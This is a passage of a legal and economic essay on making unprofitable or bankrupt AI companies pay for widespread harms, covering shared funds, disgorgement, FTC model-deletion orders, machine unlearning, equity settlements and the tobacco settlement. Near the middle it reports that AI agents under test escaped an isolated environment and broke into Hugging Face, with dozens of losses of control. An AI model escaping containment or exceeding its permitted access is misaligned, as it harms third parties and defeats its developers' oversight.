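Large companies could use a shared fund against new competitors. Members who must pay for each other's failures have a legitimate reason to demand expensive audits, but also an excuse to set standards that only large companies can afford. An exemption from competition law would make those standards harder to challenge. A public body could reduce this danger by setting the standards itself and charging companies by their number of users, without a large joining fee.

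Tran argues the opposite, that ordinary liability already favors large companies because small ones cannot survive a big claim. A state-backed fund would let more small companies take part in trials, but it would also weaken their already limited reason to be careful.

Under Price-Anderson, operators of reactors below 100 megawatts pay nothing into the second layer and need at most $74 million of private insurance. The federal government covers the rest of their liability, up to a total of $560 million. If small AI companies were similarly exempt, many of the companies most likely to leave victims unpaid would not pay the levy.

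### Keeping the right to sue

A fund could also take away victims' right to sue. People with vaccine injuries must use the program first and have only a limited right to sue afterward. Most people who claim under the separate program for emergencies cannot sue the manufacturer, even if the program rejects their claims. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) leaves open whether an AI fund should replace lawsuits or work alongside them.

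Someone who lost $10 gives up little by losing the right to sue alone, but more by losing the right to join a class action, which can make the company pay for everyone's losses. If a fund replaced class actions and only 9 percent of victims filed claims, a company whose payments into the fund were based on its claims record would be charged for only 9 percent of the harm.

Haykel describes two ways to keep some liability. No-fault car insurance in some American states still lets people with severe injuries sue. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. The second would suit diffuse harm better, especially if the law let the fund sue for the whole loss, not only the claims it had paid. The company would then owe the full $200 million however few of its users came forward. If the company had already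 gone bankrupt, the fund would probably be an unsecured creditor, and the levy would have to cover whatever the fund could not recover.

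## What can be taken from a company that has made no profit?

Unlike a shared fund, disgorgement takes money only from the offender. The payment is based on what the offender gained, so a court does not have to work out what each victim lost. This suits widespread small harms, where individual losses are hard to prove. But many AI start-ups have never made a profit, which makes their gain hard to identify.

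### A payment without a loss

Ongkaruck Sripetch ran a series of frauds involving the shares of at least 20 small companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law, asked a court to make him hand over more than $4.1 million. He objected that the SEC had not shown that any investor had lost money. All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

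Justice Neil Gorsuch explained the ruling with older cases. In one from 1936, a Kentucky man charged tourists to visit a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor couldn't enter the cave from his own property, so he lost nothing from the tours and would have received no damages. The court still awarded him a third of the profits. Disgorgement puts the wrongdoer back where he would have been without the wrong, even if the victim lost nothing.

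Victims seeking disgorgement still need a legal right that the wrongdoer has violated. The unjust enrichment claims against Clearview were untested on this point. Disgorgement also doesn't make small payments easier to deliver.

### How small errors weaken deterrence

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argue that courts should usually base liability on the harm rather than the gain because courts make mistakes. If they never did, the choice would make little difference when someone was negligent, because a person who has to hand back everything he gained has no reason to break the rules.

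Suppose someone can gain $1,000 by breaking a rule, and the court would take only the gain, which it would estimate at $950. He would keep $50, so he breaks the rule, whether the harm to others is $2,000 or $200,000. A mistake about the harm matters much less when the court charges him for the harm instead. If the harm is $20,000 and the court estimates it at $15,000, he still pays far more than he gained.

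Polinsky and Shavell work through an example with a million people. Each can do something that brings them between $1 and $100 and costs others between $1 and $100. If everyone acts only when their gain is larger than the harm, the gains exceed the harms by $16.665 million. This is how much of that benefit disappears when the court makes errors that people can foresee:

| Largest error in measuring the gain | Largest error in measuring the harm | Benefit lost if people pay their gain | Benefit lost if people pay for the harm |
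|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 32% | Less than 1% |
| $1 | $25 | 35% | 4% |

Even when the court makes much larger errors about harm than about gain, payments based on harm do better.

Payments based on gain also work badly when harm is uncertain. In another of their examples, someone gains $100 from an act that has a 50 percent chance of causing $500 of harm. If he has to hand over the $100 only when the harm occurs, he expects to pay $50 and goes ahead. Having to pay for the harm instead would deter him, because he would expect to pay $250.

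A strict liability rule based on gain would also deter too much, because a company that had to hand over its whole gain whenever it caused any harm would have no reason to do even useful things.

For negligence cases, Polinsky and Shavell suggest a compromise in which the wrongdoer pays its gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely mistakes. That might be better than paying for the harm, because larger claims cost more to fight over. They cite research that found nearly a dollar in legal costs for every dollar of liability in American injury lawsuits not involving cars.

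The comparison between harm-based and gain-based payments assumes that wrongdoers can pay. Harm-based payments deter people because the harm is often much larger than the gain, but a judgment-proof company never pays most of that larger sum, though it may be able to pay back its gain.

### Taking back the saving before anything goes wrong

The $50 million company gains $10 million by skipping a precaution that would halve a 20 percent risk of causing $200 million of harm. If a court took back that $10 million only after the fault had occurred, the company would lose nothing more, because the victims' claims would already have taken everything it had.

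The result is different if a regulator can check for the precaution and take back the $10 million even if nothing goes wrong. A careless company that was certain to be caught would lose the $10 million and still have a 20 percent chance of losing the other $40 million, for an expected loss of $18 million. A careful company has an expected loss of $14 million, so paying for the precaution is the better choice.

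This payment would deter carelessness only if the regulator caught careless companies more than half the time. If it caught only a quarter of them, the payment would have to exceed $20 million, which this company could still afford. Gain-based payments can therefore deter a company that is too poor to pay for the harm, but only if someone looks for carelessness before the harm occurs.

### Revenue, costs and gains that have left the company

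Most American courts start from net profit, or revenue minus the costs of earning it. The Supreme Court applied that limit to the SEC in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife had raised nearly $27 million from investors for a cancer treatment center that they never built. According to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Supreme Court Limits Disgorgement in SEC Enforcement Actions*, the Court suggested that even their lease payments and spending on treatment equipment were probably legitimate costs.

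An AI start-up's largest costs are computing power and salaries, which look like legitimate expenses to deduct from revenue. If it took in $30 million and spent $70 million, it has no net profit for a court to take. Character.AI's monthly losses were larger than its revenue had ever been, so disgorgement of its net profits would have produced nothing for its users.

Courts can refuse to deduct a company's costs from its revenue when the whole business is wrongful. Victims could argue this against a company that exists only to sell searches of unlawfully collected photographs. The argument would be much harder to make against a chatbot company that trained a mostly lawful model partly on data it had no right to use.

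The people behind a start-up may have gained a great deal even though the company has lost money. Suppose two founders build a product with other people's data, and investors value the company at $500 million and buy $20 million of the founders' own shares. The $20 million goes to the founders, and the company's accounts still show only losses.

*Liu* makes it harder to reach that money through the company. The SEC used to hold one defendant responsible for profits that had gone to another. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Profits-Based SEC Disgorgement Awards* (2020) reports that the Court rejected this practice, though its opinion left some room for partners who commit a wrong together. A plaintiff usually has to sue the founders themselves, as Kentucky did in the Character.AI case. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also names the chief executive,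 Sam Altman, and asks for disgorgement, damages and penalties, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### Other ways to measure the gain

Measures other than net profit are possible. Suppose a start-up takes data about two million people without permission and uses it to build a model. It has $20 million in cash. Its product has brought in $30 million but cost $70 million to build and run. Asking people for consent would have cost $3 million, and a fair price for the data would have been $3 a person. Investors value the company at $500 million, and experts attribute a tenth of that value to the data.

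| Measure of the gain | Total | For each person | Could the company pay in cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit | $0 | $0 | Nothing to pay |
| Costs it avoided | $3 million | $1.50 | Yes |
| Price of a lawful license | $6 million | $3 | Yes |
| Revenue | $30 million | $15 | No |
| Share of its valuation | $50 million | $25 | No, but it could issue shares |

The old cases in Gorsuch's opinion support several of these measures. A company in Washington state used its neighbor's egg-washing machine without permission, and the court measured its gain by the labor the machine had saved. That avoided cost exists even if the egg business was losing money. A coal company in Virginia had permission to carry coal from one tract of land across a man's property, but it also carried coal from other tracts. The owner won $500 as the "fair value" of what the company had gained, a measure close to the price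 of a license. In California, tenants who had permission to plow beet tops into the soil as fertilizer sold them as cattle feed instead, and a court gave the landowner the proceeds.

Avoided costs are often the easiest gain to calculate. A court might estimate them from what the company's competitors spend on age checks or security testing. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a similar case in which a factory saves money by not installing pollution controls. They warn that even an easily calculated gain can be underestimated, and that a small underestimate would leave the factory better off polluting. Adding a margin to the estimate would reduce that danger.

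The price of a license works best as a measure of what a company owes when a market exists. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered to license some of its books for AI training for three years at $5,000 a title, split equally with the author. A court could use such deals to value a similar book. Permission to put someone's face in a police database has no normal price, and many people would refuse at any price. Even a small price can add up to more than a company can pay. If Clearview owed $1 to each of 200 million people, the $200 million total would be nearly all of its estimated value in 2024.

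A court would also have to multiply the license price, as it would multiply damages that few victims claim. If the chance of getting caught is one in four, a company has no financial reason to ask for a license first unless the court charges at least four times the license price.

Revenue is simple to check, and a company can't reduce it by paying its managers more. But taking all of it ignores the company's real costs, and a court might treat the excess as a penalty. Taking a percentage of revenue is more practical, as in the 17 percent option in Clearview's settlement.

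A share of the company's valuation comes closest to what founders and investors gained, but it is the least certain measure, and the company would probably have to pay in shares, much like Coffee's equity fine. For an unprofitable company, avoided costs and license prices are probably the most useful measures, if courts are allowed to add enough to make up for the cases that nobody catches.

### What federal agencies can no longer collect

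The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could once ask a court for this money directly. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the lender Scott Tucker challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement over deceptive short-term loans. The Supreme Court reversed the award because the law the FTC had used only lets courts order a defendant to stop doing something (Justia).

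The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes the slower route that remains for a first offense. The FTC must first win a case before its own administrative judge and obtain an order to stop the practice. It must then sue in federal court within three years of the violation and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A start-up with six months of cash could close before the first case ended.

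The FTC can still collect money directly when a company breaks one of its formal rules, an earlier order, or certain laws, such as the one protecting children's privacy online. It could obtain $1.5 billion in refunds from Amazon because a separate law covers online subscriptions. Many small, widespread harms, such as overcharges caused by a faulty scoring model, may not fall under any of these exceptions.

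The ruling in *Sripetch* helps the SEC, which protects investors. People whose data a company has taken are not its investors, although other courts may find Gorsuch's general reasoning useful. The Court said in *Liu* that disgorged money should go to the victims, but it did not decide what happens when distributing the money is not feasible. Gorsuch also left that question open, and it matters for very large groups of victims. *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* (Campbell, Nowak and colleagues) stresses how narrow the new decision is. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that defendants should have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks disgorgement, which would make such cases slower.

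### State laws, and California's case against OpenAI

Some states give their attorneys general more power than the FTC has. New York and Arizona already allowed disgorgement when California proposed a similar law in 2023, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Supports New Victims Compensation Fund Bill* (2023). California courts can now order it in the attorney general's cases about unfair competition or false advertising. Under *Government Code section 12527.6* (Public.Law), the judge must consider any penalties and restitution the company also has to pay.

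The money goes into a state fund for victims in other cases where a company did not repay customers as a court had ordered. A rich company's gains can help the victims of a bankrupt one. The fund works a little like the industry levies, except that only companies that broke the law pay into it. But the legislature must approve the spending, and victims qualify only if the attorney general sued the company that harmed them and won an order for restitution.

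California used this power in November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. In July, AI agents that the company was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI left out safeguards and misled the public about them. It also argues that people and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments, a cost that is spread across many of them.

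According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state has asked the court to end what it calls a public nuisance, order restoration or disgorgement, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that the suit singles out one company.

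It is hard to see what profit OpenAI made from tests that went wrong. The money it saved by not building better safeguards would be a more realistic measure of its gain, but the court would need the company's records to estimate the savings. The complaint says that OpenAI has refused to give details of every incident.

The size of the penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack counted, it would be $44 million. Even the larger sum would matter little to a company that investors valued at $500 billion in 2025, so the court's orders about testing would probably have more effect than the money.

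Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The FTC has used a different remedy in cases about children's data.

### Orders to destroy models

Model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement, takes away the product instead of the profit. A company that built a model with unlawfully obtained data has to destroy the model as well as the data. The FTC does not need the power that it lost in *AMG*, because a deletion order does not collect any money. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns, to destroy algorithms derived from that data. Three later orders against ordinary businesses show how the remedy developed:

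| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data it had collected without consent, and models developed with users' photos | None |
| WW International (2022) | Its weight-loss app Kurbo collected data from children, some as young as eight, without proper parental consent | That data and any models or algorithms built with it | $1.5 million penalty |
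| Rite Aid (2023) | Its stores used face recognition that falsely identified customers as shoplifters | Customers' images and any models or algorithms derived from them | None |

The FTC turned to deletion because Everalbum's users would have struggled to prove a financial loss, and the agency had no power to fine the company for a first deception.

The Rite Aid order also barred the pharmacy chain from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC announced the order. A fine would have competed with its other debts, but the order to stop and delete did not depend on Rite Aid having money.

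Deletion may have done Everalbum very little harm. By the time the FTC announced its order, the company had closed the photo app and was selling face recognition to businesses under the name Paravision. It said that a model it had released four months earlier, in September 2020, did not use the photos. Many AI models become outdated within a year or two, and an investigation can take longer, so a company may have to destroy a model it no longer needs.

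### Can anyone check that a model is gone?

Everalbum had to give the FTC a sworn statement that it had deleted everything on the list. Lying in such a statement is a crime, and a company that violates an FTC order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Still, the agency largely depends on the company's own account. A model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, and customers or former employees may have copies.

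The company may also have used the old model to build a new one, for example by training the new model on the old one's answers. Orders that cover anything "derived" from the data should include such a model, but an investigator who checked only its training files might not find the original photos.

Technical tests may reveal that a company kept using disputed data. Models are often slightly more confident about examples they were trained on, so an investigator can compare a model's answers about the disputed data with its answers about similar data it was not trained on. Passing this test does not prove that the company stopped using the data. Anvith Thudi and colleagues have shown that training on different data can in principle produce the same final model, so the model alone cannot prove what it was trained on, and an auditor would need trustworthy records of the training.

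Some companies ignore these orders. France's data protection regulator fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete French residents' data. In 2023 the regulator added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

The remedy has had a mixed reception since then. In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order that made the location-data company Gravy Analytics delete old records and the products built from them, with exceptions such as anonymized data. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told officials to review FTC orders that might hold back AI, and in December the agency withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Rytr order did not require deletion, but its withdrawal suggests the FTC may be slower to impose strict remedies on AI companies.

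Anthropic's settlement of a private lawsuit with authors required it to destroy its pirated copies of their books, but not its trained models. States went further in 2026, when they asked the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy to keep certain models out of the sale.

### Why deletion frightens a company but pays nobody

A company with no cash can still lose its model. Suppose the start-up that took data about two million people could have bought permission for $6 million, and that its model adds $30 million to its value. If it has a one-in-four chance of being caught and would then owe the $6 million license price, it expects to pay $1.5 million, so it takes the data. If it would lose the model instead, it expects to lose $7.5 million, so it buys permission.

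The order takes the company's gain itself, so nobody had to calculate it. This avoids the measurement errors that worried Polinsky and Shavell. The order also affects founders and investors who still own shares, because those shares lose value along with the company. It cannot affect anyone who has already sold, and the company keeps whatever the model earned before the order.

Deletion adds nothing if the victims' claims would already use up the company's entire value. It is most useful when the claims would total less than that, for instance because few victims would ever file one.

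Deleting a model gives victims no money and may reduce what they would otherwise receive. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the victims received $10 million after the company sold everything for $60 million. If a deletion order had cut the sale price by $10 million, they would have received about $3.3 million. If it had cut the price by $15 million, they would have received nothing, and the lender would still have collected everything it was owed.

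Whether deleting data or a model is a poor substitute for a small payment depends on the harm. Someone whose private chats are about to pass to a stranger may care much more about having them deleted than about getting $5. A customer who lost $10 to a faulty pricing model gains little if the model is destroyed, especially if the company has already fixed it.

A court could also order deletion but delay it for six months, and let the company keep the model if it buys people's permission in that time. In the example, the model is worth $30 million, so the company would pay up to that much to keep it, and the threat of deletion could bring in more money than the license price. This would work only if the company could raise the money and reach two million people, and it would still have to remove the data of everyone who refused.

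### Removing some data without destroying the whole model

Deletion can be out of proportion to the wrong. If 1 percent of a model's training data was unlawful, an order to destroy any model built "in part" with it also destroys the value of the other 99 percent. The company can retrain the model without the disputed data, which is the only certain way to remove that data's influence. Retraining might cost a few thousand dollars for a small model, but it can cost many millions for a large language model.

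Researchers have been looking for cheaper ways to remove data from a trained model, which they call machine unlearning. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their outputs. If a company splits its data among 20 models and one person asks it to remove her records, it has to retrain only the model that used them, at about a twentieth of the cost of retraining all 20.

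Training a model in separate pieces, so that only the pieces containing the removed data need retraining, is much less useful for diffuse harm. If a model has 20 pieces and 100 people whose records are scattered among them at random ask for removal, the company will almost certainly have to retrain 19 or all 20. A company could prepare by keeping doubtful data in one piece, but a company that careful would probably not have used the data without permission. Smaller pieces also tend to make the model less accurate, and companies usually train large language models as a single whole.

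Other methods adjust a finished model to stop it giving answers based on the unwanted data. They are cheap, but the information may remain in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2024. Models whose other abilities were not damaged too much kept about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models, which is a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent.

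Similarly, a filter that blocks certain answers may stop people from seeing someone's private information, but the company keeps what it gained by training on it. A regulator that accepted either method as a substitute for deletion would need to test the model after ordinary changes such as compression, as well as in the form the company submitted.

Retraining can also help a court measure the gain. If a company trains one small version of its model with the disputed data and another without it, the difference in quality gives a rough idea of what the data was worth. The second version would have to leave out all the victims' data, because removing one person's photographs would hardly change a face recognition model. The company could then argue that each person contributed nothing, even though the model would not exist without all their photographs together.

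## Which remedies make victims depend on the offender's growth?

Victims who hold shares in a company lose money if a court orders it to delete its model, even if they wanted the model gone. The objectors in the Clearview case raised this conflict, saying the deal tied what the class would receive to the "continuation and expansion" of the practice they had sued to stop. Hamilton accepted that the class would receive more if Clearview did better. He counted this partly in the deal's favor, because in some other settlements later events could only shrink the payout.

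Whether a remedy creates this conflict depends on what can still affect the payment after the court has fixed its terms. Once a company has paid cash into a fund, its later performance doesn't affect what the victims receive. If it owes a fixed sum in installments, the victims need it to survive until the last one. The authors who settled with Anthropic were in that position, since the total would have been $1.5 billion whether or not the company grew.

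Giving victims company stock, a percentage of revenue or a share of profits creates growth-linked recovery, meaning compensation that rises and falls with the offender's later success. Victims who only need the company to remain able to pay them can support a rule that halves its profits, but victims who own a quarter of the company would bear a quarter of the rule's cost.

### Three futures for one company

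Take the company worth $50 million whose faulty app costs 20 million users $10 each. Suppose that after the harm it has a 50 percent chance of becoming worthless, a 40 percent chance of staying worth $50 million, and a 10 percent chance of becoming worth $300 million because of a new product. Its expected value is still $50 million.

If a court liquidates the company, lenders and costs take most of the sale money, leaving $10 million for the users. They could instead receive a 25 percent stake, or the law could have made the company insure against the full $200 million. A court could also order it to hand over the $10 million it saved by skipping the precaution, which I take it to pay straight away. The table shows what the users receive, in millions of dollars:

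| Remedy | Company becomes worthless (50%) | Stays worth $50 million (40%) | Grows to $300 million (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% stake, held | 0 | 12.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 25% stake, sold at once | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Full insurance | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Disgorgement of the saving | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the users who keep their stake depend on the company's growth. On average they get slightly more than they would from liquidation, but half the time they get nothing. Even in the best case, each receives $3.75 of the $10 they lost.

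The remedies also change what the company does beforehand. The precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of the fault from 20 to 10 percent. These are the owners' expected costs, in millions of dollars:

| Remedy | If careless | If careful | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | 10 | 14 | No |
| 25% stake, held or sold | 2.5 | 11 | No |
| Insurance, premium reflects care | 40 | 30 | Yes |
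| Insurance, flat $40 million premium | 40 | 50 | No |
| Disgorgement of the saving, after harm | 2 | 10 | No |

Under liquidation the owners lose everything. With the stake they keep three-quarters of the company, so the owners of a careless company have a 20 percent chance of losing only $12.5 million. The owners of a careful company have spent $10 million and have a 10 percent chance of losing another $10 million, a quarter of the remaining $40 million.

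The owners of this company would spend up to about $5.6 million to halve the risk if they expected liquidation, but only about $1.3 million if they expected to give up a quarter of the company. Neither threat would make them spend $10 million. If the precaution cost $3 million, they would take it only under the threat of liquidation, so the stake deters less, although it pays victims a little more.

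Insurance pays every user in full, and the users depend on the insurer's solvency rather than the company's. Its effect on the app's safety depends on the premium. With a flat premium, the company pays $40 million whether or not it takes the precaution, so taking it adds $10 million to the company's costs.

Disgorgement after the harm has the weakest effect because a careless company has only a 20 percent chance of having to return the $10 million. A careful company has saved nothing, so its users get nothing from this remedy if the fault occurs anyway.

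### Holding the stake or selling it

If a trustee sold the 25 percent stake on the day of the settlement, a buyer might pay about $12.5 million, or 62 cents per user. The users would have that money whatever happened next. The owners would still have lost a quarter of the company, so the sale wouldn't change their reason to be careful. Victims compensated in shares depend on the company only while somebody holds the shares on their behalf.

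Selling early means accepting a discount, because the buyer takes on a 50 percent chance of losing everything. If the discount were 20 percent, the users would do no better than in a liquidation. The Fire Victim Trust gained by waiting for PG&E's share price to rise, but for more than three years its beneficiaries bore the risk that it would fall.

No user will campaign for the company to protect a stake worth 62 cents, but the people who act for all the users have more to gain. Schaack points out that class lawyers who take their fee from the stake have less reason to demand limits that would reduce the company's value. If Clearview's value had risen by $100 million before a sale, the class's fund would have gained $23 million, of which the lawyers would have received about $9 million.

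The gain per person depends on the number of claimants too. With 100,000 valid claims, the same rise would have been worth about $140 to the average claimant. If all of the perhaps 200 million people in the database had shared it, each would have gained 7 cents. So when few people claim, each claimant gains far more from growth, while everyone in the database is subject to the extra searches.

### How much depends on the assumptions

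Users do better with the stake than with liquidation only because liquidation leaves them so little. If the company had borrowed less and $30 million remained, they would need 60 percent of the company to do as well on average as they would in liquidation.

Most of the stake's value also depends on an unlikely success, since the one-in-ten chance of reaching $300 million accounts for $7.5 million of the $12.5 million average. If the settlement put off new investors, cutting the chance of success to 5 percent and raising the chance of failure to 55 percent, the stake would be worth $8.75 million on average, less than liquidation would yield.

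A larger stake would pay users more and deter owners more. If the users took 80 percent of the company, as the Manville trust did, they would receive $40 million on average, and the owners would spend up to about $4.3 million to halve the risk, compared with $5.6 million under liquidation. Only a 100 percent stake would deter them as much as liquidation, and owners have no reason to agree to that in a settlement.

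Multiplying the payment could strengthen disgorgement, but the $10 million precaution would be worthwhile to a careless company only if it expected to pay more than $50 million after the harm. That is more than the company owns. Taking away the saving before any harm occurs works better, provided that a regulator checks whether the company took the precaution.

The insurance results assume that all the users claim and that an insurer will sell the full $200 million of cover. If the policy paid only $20 million, the users would receive that amount from the insurer whatever happened to the company, but anything more would again depend on the company.

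### Payments that follow cigarettes

The longest real-world test of growth-linked recovery is the American tobacco settlement of 1998. State governments had sued cigarette companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and 46 states settled with the four largest manufacturers. The companies must pay every year for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General. The states receive the money, and smokers get no direct payment. Viscusi and Hersch describe the arrangement as equivalent to a tax on each pack rather than conventional damages.

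The *Master Settlement Agreement* (R.J. Reynolds' copy, 2024) ties the cigarette companies' payments to how many cigarettes they ship. The base is 475.656 billion cigarettes a year, roughly what the companies sold before the settlement. If they ship fewer, the payment falls by 98 percent of the percentage shortfall. In 2025 they shipped 109.9 billion, or 23 percent of the base, so a scheduled payment of $100 would shrink to about $25. If shipments had grown beyond the base, the payments would have grown in proportion.

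There are two offsets. Payments rise with inflation, by at least 3 percent a year, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. At that minimum rate, the $25 would have become about $53 after 26 years. The companies must also restore part of the reduction if their cigarette profits exceed the 1996 level, adjusted for inflation, by up to $250 million for each extra $1 billion of profit. The states' payments therefore depend on the industry's profits as well as its sales.

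NAAG publishes both the shipments (*MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999-2025*, 2026) and the payments (*Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026*, 2026). Each payment depends on the previous year's sales:

| Sales year | Cigarettes shipped by the original companies | Paid to states the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 409 billion | $5.96 billion |
| 2008 | 300 billion | $7.65 billion |
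| 2021 | 171 billion | $7.33 billion |
| 2025 | 110 billion | $5.07 billion, by April 21 |

Shipments fell by 73 percent between 1999 and 2025, but the yearly payment fell by only 15 percent, before allowing for inflation. For about twenty years, increases built into the agreement kept the decline in shipments from showing up in state budgets. Since 2022 the payments have dropped by almost a third. By the end of 2025 the states had received about $171 billion, compared with the $206 billion they originally expected by then.

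The states understood the link from the start. At a 1999 hearing of the North Dakota Legislature, a representative asked whether the money would stop if virtually everyone quit smoking. Heidi Heitkamp, the state's attorney general, replied, "That is right." She also urged legislators to pass a statute recommended by the settlement. If the settling companies lost market share to rivals, a state with the statute would keep at least 35 percent of its payments, while a state without it could lose everything. The statute makes companies outside the settlement set aside money for each cigarette they sell, which reduces their price advantage. So the states had a financial reason to protect the companies they had sued from cheaper competitors. Even so, the original companies' share of the market fell from about 93 percent in 1999 to 69 percent in 2025.

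### Selling the tobacco money

Some governments raised cash immediately by selling bonds to be repaid from future tobacco money, much as the trustee in the example could turn the stake into cash. New York City sold its right to the payments to a corporation it had created for the purpose. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*, the city was close to its borrowing limit and might otherwise have had to cut its building program.

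Investors who bought tobacco bonds took on the risk that people would smoke less. On June 1, 2026, the corporation that had issued such bonds for Nassau County, on Long Island, missed a payment, the first such default in the market. Tobacco Reporter attributes the default to falling cigarette consumption and reports that the bonds, issued in 2006, were trading at an all-time low of 52 cents on the dollar. The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026) predicts more defaults. The county had received its cash twenty years earlier, as users would if they sold their stake before the company failed.

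Until a government sells its right to future settlement payments, it is as exposed to the offender's finances as a government that plans to keep the payments. By April 2003, governments in 17 states had issued about $19 billion of tobacco bonds. Several then reconsidered their plans because a court case in Illinois had put the payments in doubt, according to *Philip Morris makes tobacco payment, market still leery* (2003).

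### When the states stood by Philip Morris

In March 2003 Judge Nicholas Byron ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion to Illinois smokers, who said the company had misled them about the safety of "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, which guaranteed that the smokers would get their money if the appeal failed. Philip Morris warned that if it posted the bond, it might miss a payment of about $2.5 billion that it owed the states on April 15.

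Thirty-seven attorneys general asked Byron to set a bond large enough to protect the Illinois smokers without endangering the states' payments. They said they were protecting "innocent third parties", meaning the states and the people who relied on programs that the money supported, according to a press release from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. They argued that a $12 billion bond would defeat its own purpose if it drove the company into bankruptcy. Many states had already budgeted the money, the Southeast Missourian reported in *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*.

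The day before the payment was due, Judge Byron cut Philip Morris's appeal bond to $6.8 billion (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Slashes Philip Morris' Appeal Bond*). A higher court later restored the $12 billion requirement, and in September the Illinois Supreme Court cut it almost in half. In 2005 that court overturned the verdict, so the smokers received nothing.

The states had sued Philip Morris over the harm it did to smokers. Five years later, most of them asked a court to reduce the security for a judgment that other smokers had won against the company. This is weaker evidence about dependence on growth than it seems, because the states needed Philip Morris to stay solvent until April 15 and would have needed that just as much if it had owed them a fixed sum. Any remedy paid in installments can put victims in this position.

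Money did not decide every state's choice, either. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, but it did not sign the brief. California Healthline reported in *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris' Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* that the attorneys general also threatened to sue Philip Morris if it missed the payment.

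### Did the money make states go easy on smoking?

Average state cigarette taxes rose by nearly 90 percent between 1998 and 2002, according to *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006). Trogdon and Sloan compared changes across states and concluded that the lawsuits caused about 10 cents a pack of the increase. If the settlement payments had made states want more smoking, those states might have kept cigarette taxes low.

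This evidence is weaker than it looks because a tax increase also raises money. In 2007 state and local taxes came to about 88 cents a pack and the settlement to about 43 cents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cigarette Tax Increase to Finance SCHIP*. Suppose smokers in a state buy 100 million packs a year, and sales fall by a tenth when the state adds a dollar of tax. The state collects $90 million from the new tax and loses about $9 million from the old one, so a state that cared only about revenue would also have raised the tax.

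Prevention programs are a better test, because they reduce smoking without bringing in money. Critics at the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *Real Issue in Illinois Case is…*, cited a finding that only 4 percent of the states' settlement money for fiscal year 2003 went to tobacco prevention. The attorneys general told Byron that more than half went to public health programs, which also included medical care and immunizations. Governments that profited from smoking would be expected to spend little on prevention, but so would governments short of money.

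The tobacco settlement's payment formula gave any one state little reason to encourage smoking. Payments depend on national sales, and each state receives a roughly fixed percentage. California gets about 13 percent, so at the 2007 rate, each pack a Californian did not buy cost the state about 6 cents of settlement money, besides the tax on that pack. A smaller state lost less than a cent. The states as a group depended on smokers for these payments, but each could reduce smoking within its borders while the others bore most of the lost payments.

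Tobacco companies raised cigarette prices to cover what they owed under the settlement. Smokers bore much of that cost, which limits how far the settlement punished shareholders, but higher prices also persuade people to smoke less. NAAG reports that cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019. Higher taxes and bans on indoor smoking also contributed, so the settlement doesn't account for the whole decline.

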